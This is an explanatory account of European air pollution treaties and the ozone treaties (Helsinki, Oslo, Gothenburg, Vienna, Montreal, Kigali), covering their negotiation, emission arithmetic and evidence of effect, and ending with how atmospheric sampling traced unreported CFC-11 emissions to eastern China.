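Lowering deposition by one tonne costs 1,000 euros through cuts in A and 800 euros through cuts in B, so the cheapest solution makes cuts in B until no options remain there. The total cost falls by 800 euros, but B's share doubles, so the model's answer could only be a starting point for negotiation.

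The Oslo Protocol of 1994 was similarly lopsided. Patt notes in *Transboundary air pollution* that Germany promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 87 per cent and Greece by 4 per cent. The protocol had no scheme to compensate countries with the larger cuts, though these countries did benefit from their spending, including through less damage to their own buildings. Modellers estimated that Oslo saved several billion euros a year compared with equal percentage cuts that would protect the same amount of nature. They were judging their own work, but the direction of the result follows from their method, since the model could have picked equal percentage cuts if they had been cheaper.

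The Oslo scenario could not have been calculated without knowing whose sulphur landed where and how much each place could bear. Shared measurement mattered less for Helsinki, where officials could have agreed on the 30 per cent cut without EMEP, and very nearly did. Bargaining later altered the Oslo results, but negotiators started from a table of numbers that fifteen years of joint work had made possible.

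### How Britain came round

Britain had rejected a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions, but nine years later it signed the Oslo protocol and promised to cut its emissions by 80 per cent from the 1980 level by 2010.

One explanation is that the new method dealt with Britain's stated objection that Helsinki's target had no scientific basis, since critical loads provided one. Britain had also stayed in the convention's technical work after refusing to sign. A British official, Adrian Sinfield, chaired the first meeting of the task force on cost modelling in 1987. British researchers supplied several of the models that the task force compared with RAINS, so by 1994 Britain was negotiating over calculations that its own experts had helped to check.

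Björkbom writes that British resistance "evaporated" after the government defeated the coal miners' union and was free to deregulate the state-owned energy industry. Power companies could then replace coal with gas, which contains hardly any sulphur. He also acknowledges the scientific and economic arguments for the change. Britain also faced reduction targets for its existing large power plants under a 1988 European Community directive, which applied whether or not it had joined the Helsinki Protocol.

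The science gave Britain a respectable reason to change its position, but it probably would not have been enough if the country had still been committed to burning its own coal.

### Gothenburg and the negotiations of 2026

Governments could not simply write an Oslo-style protocol for nitrogen oxides alone. Nitrogen oxides acidify soil and water, as sulphur does, but they also over-fertilise ecosystems and help form ground-level ozone, which harms crops and lungs. Ammonia contributes to acidification and over-fertilisation, and volatile organic compounds help form ozone. The cheapest way to protect a forest might therefore be to cut emissions from farms instead of power stations. Researchers extended RAINS to model all four pollutants and their effects together, and governments used the results to negotiate the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol.

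Thirty-one parties signed it, and it entered into force on 17 May 2005. A review two years later found substantial cuts in emissions and the first signs of recovery in nature. But progress was uneven. Johannessen reports a projection that 7 per cent of the convention's area would still be at risk from acidity in 2010, and 48 per cent from excess nitrogen.

When the parties amended the protocol in 2012, their main concern was human health. Large studies had linked fine particles to premature deaths, and the parties added limits on these particles. The amendment did not enter into force until 7 October 2019, after Luxembourg became the eighteenth party to ratify it, according to the environmental group AirClim. This was less than three months before 2020, the amendment's main deadline.

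The parties decided in December 2023 to revise the protocol again. Two years later they agreed on a framework for calculating new limits, with the aim of halving harm to health and ecosystems across the region from 2015 levels by 2040. Two technical choices could weaken the result, according to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*. The calculation ignores the ageing of the population, although older people are more vulnerable to polluted air, and this would probably mean modest new commitments for the European Union. The parties have also not settled whether the target covers the most sensitive ecosystems or those of medium sensitivity. Covering the most sensitive ones would require much deeper cuts, especially in ammonia.

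Governments now argue over the modelling that made the Oslo protocol possible before they start bargaining. Spranger (2026), who chairs the negotiations, reports in *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* that in December 2025 the parties paused their preparations for negotiating national cuts. The pause gave governments time to check with the modellers the forecast of what each country would emit without new limits.

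Many of the countries that have never joined are in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia. Some lack emission inventories good enough to support a percentage cut. In statements from May 2026, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2026), the European Union proposes letting these countries begin with interim targets, which modellers could help to set, while they improve their inventories. It would combine these targets with minimum standards for the most important kinds of plant and vehicle. The existing protocol has long technical annexes of such standards, and the Union accepts that their number is one of the main obstacles to ratification. It wants the annexes to be shorter but still partly binding, because it fears that national targets alone could be "toothless".

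The Union supports moving the end of the negotiations to 2028. The Executive Body is due to consider all the open questions at its session on 7 to 10 December 2026.

### Did the protocols reduce emissions?

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by 80 per cent or more since their peak between 1980 and 1990, according to Grennfelt and colleagues. All the parties to the Helsinki Protocol met their target, and by 1993 they had together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half. These figures show that the parties complied, but not how much sulphur they would have emitted without a treaty.

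Several facts suggest that emissions would have fallen a good deal without the protocols. Many countries were switching to nuclear power and natural gas under plans made before the convention. Grennfelt and colleagues note that large reductions in Eastern Europe came only when the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Some countries that did not join the Helsinki Protocol cut emissions as much as those that did. Governments that already expected to meet a target were also the most likely to sign.

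Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, examined the policies of individual governments and concluded that the Helsinki Protocol had lowered emissions below what they would otherwise have been. He called the mechanism "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that display running totals of donations at charity drives. On Levy's account, the protocols worked less by forcing governments to act than by showing their commitments and results side by side. A government that lagged behind had to explain itself to its neighbours and its own voters. If he is right, reporting and monitoring caused some of the emission cuts usually credited to the limit. But this kind of study depends on the author's judgement of what each government would have done without the treaty.

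In 1997, the economists James Murdoch, Todd Sandler and Keith Sargent statistically modelled how far European countries cut their emissions in the 1980s. Their model accounted for the wind, which determines how much of a country's pollution falls at home and how much arrives from its neighbours. They too found larger sulphur reductions than they would have expected without the protocol. The model explained sulphur cuts better than nitrogen oxide cuts, which is consistent with traffic emissions being harder to control.

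Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that such studies treated membership as if it were random. If countries with cheap gas sign and countries with cheap coal don't, the signatories' emissions will fall faster even when the treaty has no effect. Ringquist and Kostadinova therefore modelled the decision to ratify together with the change in emissions. Countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol did reduce their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had no discernible effect once the analysis accounted for which countries had chosen to join.

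Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta similarly found no significant effect from either the Helsinki or the Oslo protocol in a 2011 study of 30 European countries, using data from 1960 to 2002. They compared the change in emissions among countries that joined with the change among those that did not. If emissions fell by 50 per cent in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, they would attribute only the 5-point difference to the treaty. They also allowed for each country's existing trend, so that they would not attribute to a protocol a decline that had begun before it.

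The question remains open. In later work, an economist used a new global dataset to estimate how emissions would have developed if countries had not ratified the protocols. By this estimate, the Helsinki and Sofia protocols and the 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds led to sizeable reductions.

Comparing European countries that joined the treaty with those that stayed out could hide a real effect, because the treaty may also have influenced the countries that stayed out. Britain, for example, was outside the Helsinki Protocol, but it attended the convention's meetings, its experts worked on the models, and the 1988 directive on large power plants applied to it. Byrne describes that directive as linked to the convention and says that the European Union adopted part of its air pollution law to carry out commitments under the protocols. In a study that counts Britain as untreated, any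 British cuts that came about in these ways will make the treaty look less effective.

Byrne assesses the convention's first 35 years from a legal perspective, asking whether states complied, whether the institutions helped them comply, and whether the arrangements were fair and drew in the countries that mattered. Compliance was generally good, with some failures in reporting and on individual pollutants. He concludes that the convention has on the whole helped states agree on contentious issues and reduce air pollution, but has serious problems with participation and funding. In his view, European Union policy has been the main driving force among EU members since 1992. This makes it even harder to isolate the effect of Oslo and Gothenburg, because most countries with ambitious targets under those protocols were also subject to EU law on the same pollutants.

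## The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone

Governments took fifteen years to get from the 1979 air pollution convention to sulphur limits based on the harm sulphur does. With ozone, they got from a convention to binding limits in two and a half years. On 22 March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which contains no binding limits. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone. Governments had been negotiating over limits for years before Vienna, and the convention was partly what remained when those talks failed. It was not simply a first step that worked as planned, as the short gap might suggest.

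### Spray cans and the failed talks

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace hazardous gases in home refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans as well. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, argued in *Nature* that the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous higher up. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light breaks the molecules apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

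Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. This prediction came from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

The United States, which made and used about a third of the world's CFCs, acted on the prediction anyway. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden imposed similar bans. In 1980 the European Community adopted a milder policy, which capped its companies' capacity to produce CFCs and called for a 30 per cent cut in their use in spray cans.

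International work began with research, when a 1977 meeting held by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) agreed on a World Plan of Action for studying the ozone layer. In January 1982 a UNEP working group began drafting a treaty, and the Nordic countries soon proposed that it include limits on CFCs. By 1984 they were coordinating with Canada and the United States as the "Toronto Group", which wanted other countries to ban or sharply reduce CFCs in spray cans. The European Community instead proposed a worldwide version of its own cap on production capacity.

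Each side was asking the other to do what it had already done at home. A spray-can ban would have required little more of the United States, but European companies still filled most of their cans with CFCs. The capacity cap suited European producers, whose factories were partly idle and could raise output for years before reaching it. Each side also had a fair objection to the other's plan. A spray-can ban would cut emissions once, but growth in refrigeration and foam would then push them up again, and a capacity cap would have no effect until producers had used up their spare capacity.

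The science did not add urgency either. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984, better measurements of the chemical reactions had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent.

The negotiators could not agree on limits, so they settled for a framework treaty, as Stimson's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recounts. Article 2 of *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against human activities likely to harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer. Other articles require them to cooperate on research and systematic observation and to exchange information. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances for scientists to study.

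Unlike the 1979 air pollution convention, the Vienna Convention included a procedure for adopting protocols. The Toronto Group also persuaded the Vienna conference to pass a resolution asking UNEP to restart the talks on limits, with the aim of signing a protocol in 1987. This resolution probably did more for the Montreal Protocol than anything in the convention. The convention did not enter into force until 22 September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol, so at the time of adoption its conference of the parties had never met and its research duties did not yet bind anyone.

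### The ozone hole and its unknown cause

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a large part of the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. Staff there had measured ozone from the ground since 1957. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure, to below 200. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but the software had marked them as probable errors. NASA scientists checked the satellite readings and found that the loss extended over most of Antarctica.

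No one had predicted an ozone loss on this scale. A national research programme discovered it after taking the same kind of measurement for nearly thirty years, although no treaty had called for this monitoring.

A large scientific assessment, sponsored by NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and several other bodies, followed in early 1986. About 150 scientists from several countries took part. They found that atmospheric levels of the two most common CFCs had almost doubled in ten years. They expected the world to lose about 9 per cent of its ozone by the second half of the twenty-first century if emissions continued at the 1980 rate. American and European officials, who had tended to cite their own national studies, now had one set of figures to argue from.

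The assessment did not explain the Antarctic hole. Scientists were considering at least three explanations:

- chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, with the help of reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter;
- changes in the winds were bringing ozone-poor air up from below;
- the sun's activity had increased the amount of nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone.

An American expedition in 1986 found signs of unusual chlorine chemistry but could not rule out winds as the cause of the hole. The decisive evidence came from a research aircraft that flew into the hole from southern Chile in August and September 1987. As the plane entered the hole, chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose steeply and ozone fell. One of the clearest records came from a flight on 16 September, the day governments adopted the protocol in Montreal. The team announced its preliminary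 results two weeks later.

Negotiators therefore agreed on limits without knowing what had caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they left Antarctica out of the discussions and relied on the global models. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole nevertheless made a precautionary treaty seem reasonable, whatever delegates said in the negotiations. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the most detailed history of the period, gives the hole much less weight and emphasises the 1986 assessment. Litfin's claim is hard to test, because a delegate worried about the hole had good reason to talk about the models instead.

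Formal talks resumed in December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted a freeze and at most a modest cut. The final 50 per cent cut was a political compromise, like the 30 per cent cut in the Helsinki sulphur protocol. Shared modelling had more influence on which chemicals the protocol covered than on the size of the cut. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, scientists ran several control plans through their models and found that limiting only the two most common CFCs would leave too much chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere. The protocol covers five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

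### The limits and their arithmetic

CFCs leak from millions of refrigerators, foams and cans, which no government could meter. But only a few companies produced them, and imports and exports passed through customs. The protocol therefore limits production and consumption, which it defines like this:

consumption = production + imports − exports

This is the amount a country adds to its own supply in a year. Some may sit in a refrigerator for twenty years, but nearly all of it eventually reaches the air unless someone destroys it.

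The chemicals differ in how much harm they do, so each has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage one kilogram does compared with one kilogram of CFC-11. The protocol gave CFC-11 and CFC-12 a value of 1, CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. For a group of substances s:

C = Σₛ wₛ × (Pₛ + Iₛ − Xₛ)

Here C is the country's consumption in weighted tonnes, wₛ is the potential of each substance, and Pₛ, Iₛ and Xₛ are the tonnes produced, imported and exported. Suppose a country had these figures for 1986, the base year:

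| | Produced | Imported | Exported | Weight | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 10,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 6,000 |
| CFC-12 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 |
| CFC-113 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
| Total | | | | | 12,000 |

Its weighted production was 14,000 tonnes (10,000 of CFC-11 plus 0.8 × 5,000 of CFC-113). The 1987 schedule would have given it these limits:

| From July | Consumption, % of 1986 | Production, % of 1986 | Consumption limit | Production limit |
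|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 100 | 110 | 12,000 | 15,400 |
| 1993 | 80 | 90 | 9,600 | 12,600 |
| 1998 | 50 | 65 | 6,000 | 9,100 |

The limits applied to all five CFCs together, so the country could choose where to cut. It could meet the 1993 consumption limit by giving up CFC-113, which would cut its consumption to 8,000 tonnes. Halons had a separate limit, a freeze at the 1986 level from 1992. The extra production allowance was for supplying developing countries and for letting companies in different countries combine their output in fewer factories.

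The Montreal Protocol limited both production and consumption, which settled a dispute over which of the two to limit. Limits on production alone would have left countries without factories dependent on whatever existing producers chose to export, while limits on consumption alone would have let producers expand their exports freely. The choice also affected which companies would keep the world market, because the European Community exported much of its output and the United States very little.

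The formula required figures that most governments had never published. Before the protocol, the best production data came from a voluntary industry survey that left out the Soviet Union and China. The protocol required each party to report its 1986 figures, which set its baseline, and then to report every year. Scientists had been monitoring CFCs in the air since the early 1970s, but reporting production became compulsory only when the limits were introduced.

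To enter into force, the protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

### Tightening the schedule

Halving consumption would not have stopped CFCs from accumulating. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC, of which 1 per cent breaks down each year, and the world emits 6 units a year. The total grows by 5 units. If the world halves its emissions to 3 units, the total still grows by 2. The total holds steady only if emissions fall to 1 unit, a cut of 83 per cent. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the real gases required a cut of about 85 per cent.

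In March 1988, within months of the signing, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole, and that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Earlier that month DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. A year later the European Community's environment ministers agreed to phase them out by the end of the century. This sequence is much better evidence that measurement led to limits than anything from before 1987, because a company and several governments changed position soon after seeing the results.

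The protocol's "adjustments" clause let the parties act quickly. Under article 2, they can tighten the schedule for any substance already on the list by a decision at their regular meeting. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and since 1990 it must include majorities of both developing and industrial parties. Unlike an ordinary amendment, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice. A state consents to this procedure in advance when it ratifies the protocol. In practice, the parties have worked by consensus.

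In London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to the end of 1995. Both decisions changed only the percentages and dates, keeping the same formula and base year. Adding new substances still requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 added two common solvents, the pesticide methyl bromide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that many companies had adopted in place of CFCs.

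### Trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund

A country that stayed out of the protocol could have attracted the industry that members were giving up. To prevent this, the protocol banned parties from importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of entry into force. The ban later extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1993, exports to non-parties would also count towards the exporter's consumption. If 1,000 of the 4,000 tonnes exported in the example went to a non-party, the country's consumption would be 13,000 tonnes instead of 12,000. In 1990 the parties agreed to ban such exports altogether. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt.

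Stimson describes the threat to trade as a significant incentive for countries to join and comply. This feature interests the economist Scott Barrett most, since his theory concerns treaties that leave countries worse off if they stay out. The threat worked best on countries that depended on imported chemicals or sold refrigerators abroad. China and India, which could make their own CFCs for very large home markets, initially refused to join.

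The 1987 text offered developing countries a ten-year delay as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year. China then had about 1.1 billion people and India about 800 million, so at the permitted level they could have used 330,000 and 240,000 tonnes a year, together about half of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. Both governments objected that rich countries had caused the problem and that those countries' companies would own the patents on the substitutes.

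In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a factory spends 2 million dollars converting to a substitute and saves 500,000 dollars in running costs, the incremental cost is 1.5 million. The fund's first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both did within two years. Seven developing and seven industrial countries govern the fund, and a decision needs a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other group.

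Contributions had reached 5 billion dollars by November 2023. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on 695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Only 360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

The fund also shaped how the parties deal with non-compliance. An Implementation Committee of ten parties reviews the annual reports and any case that another government or the secretariat raises. Governments can also report themselves, and many have, because this can bring extra time and assistance. The committee makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the protocol, including its trading rights.

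Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the deadline. The parties made financial help conditional on better data and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Donors then paid to close the Russian factories, and production ended in 2000. The procedure depends on governments' own figures, though, and did not detect the illegal CFC-11 production in China that scientists later found by sampling the air.

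### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. That October, after seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that the legal justification for extending the protocol to HFCs came from the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose general duties cover climate changes that affect the ozone layer.

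The arithmetic for HFCs is the same as for CFCs, except that the weights measure how much each gas warms the climate compared with carbon dioxide. R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, has a weight of about 2,088, and HFC-32, one of its replacements, has a weight of 675. A country that replaces R-410A with the same tonnage of HFC-32 cuts its weighted consumption from that refrigerant by 68 per cent.

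| Group | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

A few former Soviet states have a slightly different timetable for the early cuts. Each party's cuts are measured against its own baseline. They don't amount to a full phase-out because substitutes are hard to find for some uses, such as asthma inhalers and fire protection in aircraft.

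The secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. Because Kigali is an amendment, it binds only the 175 of the protocol's 198 parties that have ratified it. The others will face trade restrictions on HFCs from 2033.

### Explanations for the protocol's success

The secretariat reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Benedick gives most of the credit to diplomacy. In his account, the United States pressed other governments for strong limits, scientists worked closely with officials, and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, resolved the hardest disputes in private meetings with a few delegations. He also praises negotiators for acting before the science was certain and for designing a treaty they could revise. Benedick was defending his own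 work, but other histories confirm much of what he describes. His explanation fits the timing less well. Tolba and several of the same governments had tried and failed to agree on limits before 1985, so something besides skilful diplomacy must have changed.

Parson's answer is two kinds of assessment. The scientific assessment of 1986 gave both sides a common estimate of the danger. After 1987, panels of engineers, many from companies that used CFCs, assessed how fast each industry could stop using the chemicals. In 1989 they concluded that industrial countries could eliminate nearly all their CFC use by 2000, and the parties adopted that date the following year. The stricter limit created a market for substitutes, so companies developed more of them, which allowed the next panel to recommend an earlier date.

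Electronics manufacturers, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which many of them thought irreplaceable in 1987. Engineers who met through the panels compared results, and within a few years companies had switched to water-based cleaners or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The panels gave governments information that the producers had little reason to volunteer. The engineers also had a reason to take part, because they learned what other companies had tried.

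A third explanation is that the industry was small and did not need CFCs to survive. Stimson cites a count of 15 manufacturers. CFCs brought DuPont about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the company could expect to sell the substitutes at a higher price. It also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone, because a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had forced the Environmental Protection Agency to decide on new domestic rules. An international limit would also apply to DuPont's European competitors. In September 1986 the company publicly supported one.

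The record doesn't fit very well with the stronger claim, made by some writers, that the protocol was a business strategy for DuPont. The company had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and it was still arguing against deep cuts in early March 1988. DuPont did not lead the push for limits, but its interests made them easier to accept once governments seemed determined to impose them.

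The American government also expected the protocol's benefits to far exceed its cost. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and bring benefits worth over 3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits estimate covered people born over more than a century and depended on the value assigned to each life, but even a tenth of it would be more than 16 times the cost.

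Parson's account seems strongest for the years after 1987, because it explains why the limits kept tightening and why companies could meet them. The signing of the Protocol probably required the common scientific estimate, the threat of American regulation and an industry that could afford to accept limits. The research duties in the Vienna Convention play little part in any of these explanations.

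### The state of the ozone layer

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the last full official assessment, published in 2022. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 in the rest of the world. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already out, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

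The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

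One exemption is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The limits do not cover CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. The magazine Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks and debris from spacecraft burning up in the atmosphere could together delay full recovery by up to a decade.

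The network that would detect such a delay is shrinking. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the long-term recovery was disappearing. Two months later in Kigali, the parties discussed building more stations to measure the controlled gases, particularly in the global South. They could not agree on the terms for host countries and made no decision.

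## How air sampling exposed unreported CFC-11 production

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all legal production of CFCs by 2010, and governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006. But in May 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They based this finding on air samples, many taken thousands of kilometres from the nearest foam factory.

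### Inferring emissions from concentrations

CFC-11 leaves the atmosphere at a slow and fairly steady rate, as ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks it apart. If the gas has a lifetime of τ years, a fraction 1/τ of it disappears each year. Treating the whole atmosphere as a single well-mixed box gives:

yearly change in M = E − M/τ

Here M is the mass of CFC-11 in the air and E is the amount the world emits in a year. Scientists can measure M and its yearly change, so if they know the lifetime they can work out E:

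E = M/τ + yearly change in M

Between 2002 and 2012 the air held about 6 million tonnes of CFC-11 on average. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. Without any emissions, the total would have fallen by 1.7 per cent a year. It fell by only 0.85 per cent, or 51,000 tonnes, so emissions must have added about 53,000 tonnes a year.

Some emissions were expected even without cheating, because old foam and cooling equipment still contained well over a million tonnes of CFC-11, which was slowly leaking out. This store, which scientists call the "bank", was emptying, so emissions should have declined. But between 2014 and 2018 the total in the air, by then about 5.6 million tonnes, fell by only 0.5 per cent a year, or 28,000 tonnes. About 97,000 tonnes were disappearing from the air each year, so emissions must have risen to about 69,000 tonnes a year.

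The lifetime is uncertain, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years. Repeating the calculation with values near each end of that range shows how much this matters:

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions per year, 2002–2012 | Emissions per year, 2014–2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 82,000 tonnes | 96,000 tonnes | 14,000 tonnes |
| 57.5 years | 53,000 tonnes | 69,000 tonnes | 16,000 tonnes |
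| 65 years | 41,000 tonnes | 58,000 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes |

The estimated level of emissions is twice as high in the top row as in the bottom row, but the estimated increase is nearly the same. Air sampling is therefore much better at detecting a change in emissions than at determining their total.

### The global increase after 2012

The NOAA team used a slightly more detailed version of this calculation, with separate boxes for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and for the stratosphere. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) applies it to measurements from 12 remote sites and estimates emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016. Annual emissions therefore rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent. The ranges are one standard deviation,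 so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling inside them.

Changes in the winds could also have slowed the decline in CFC-11. If the winds had carried less of it up to the stratosphere, less would have broken down. But the team also found that the gap in concentrations between the hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so new emissions raise northern concentrations first. In computer simulations, changes in the winds alone did not widen the gap.

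The other evidence came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall each autumn with those of two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. Levels of the two chemicals had moved together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 levels had not moved with them until then.

The winds seemed to explain part of the slowdown. Montzka and colleagues warned that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. Later calculations that corrected for the weather found that emissions were 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2018 than in 2008–2012, an increase close to the original estimate.

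Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the gas could be coming from old products. If the reported production figures were right, the leak rate from those products would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought improbable. Demolishing old buildings does release CFC-11, but those emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, though probably not much. The team concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

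### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible, because the signal becomes more diffuse with distance from the source, as the atmospheric scientist Matt Rigby told Eos. Rigby's team turned to two stations much closer to the suspected region, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which take frequent measurements. When the wind brings polluted air to a station, the CFC-11 concentration temporarily jumps above its background level.

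The researchers used weather data to calculate where the air in each of these plumes had been, and then searched for the pattern of emissions that best matched all the readings. In a simplified case, two regions, A and B, lie upwind of one station. On Monday, the winds are such that each 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions from A adds 2 units to the reading, and each 1,000 tonnes from B adds 1. On Thursday, the figures are 1 and 3. The station records 20 units above background on both days. With A and B in thousands of tonnes:

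2A + B = 20

A + 3B = 20

Only A = 8 and B = 4 fit the readings from both days, so region A emits 8,000 tonnes a year and region B emits 4,000. Real calculations use years of readings and many regions, and errors in the modelled winds cause errors in the estimated emissions.

The CFC-11 researchers estimated emissions from the air measurements, whereas EMEP's modellers started from the emissions that governments reported. A false national report therefore could not distort the CFC-11 estimates in the same way.

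In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues found that yearly emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise and came mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the global rise. It might be in other parts of China, where the two stations can hardly detect emissions, or in other countries.

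South Korea and Japan could make these measurements without China's permission because the wind carried CFC-11 from China to their monitoring stations. This is a large advantage over inspections, which require a government to let foreign inspectors in.

### The search for the factories

The air samples could not identify individual factories, or even the industry responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached companies directly. Its report *Blowing It*, published in July 2018, ten months before Rigby's results, presented evidence from 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that they were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Executives described the practice as common throughout the industry. Their admissions showed what the gas was used for, but 18 companies are too few to establish how common the practice was.

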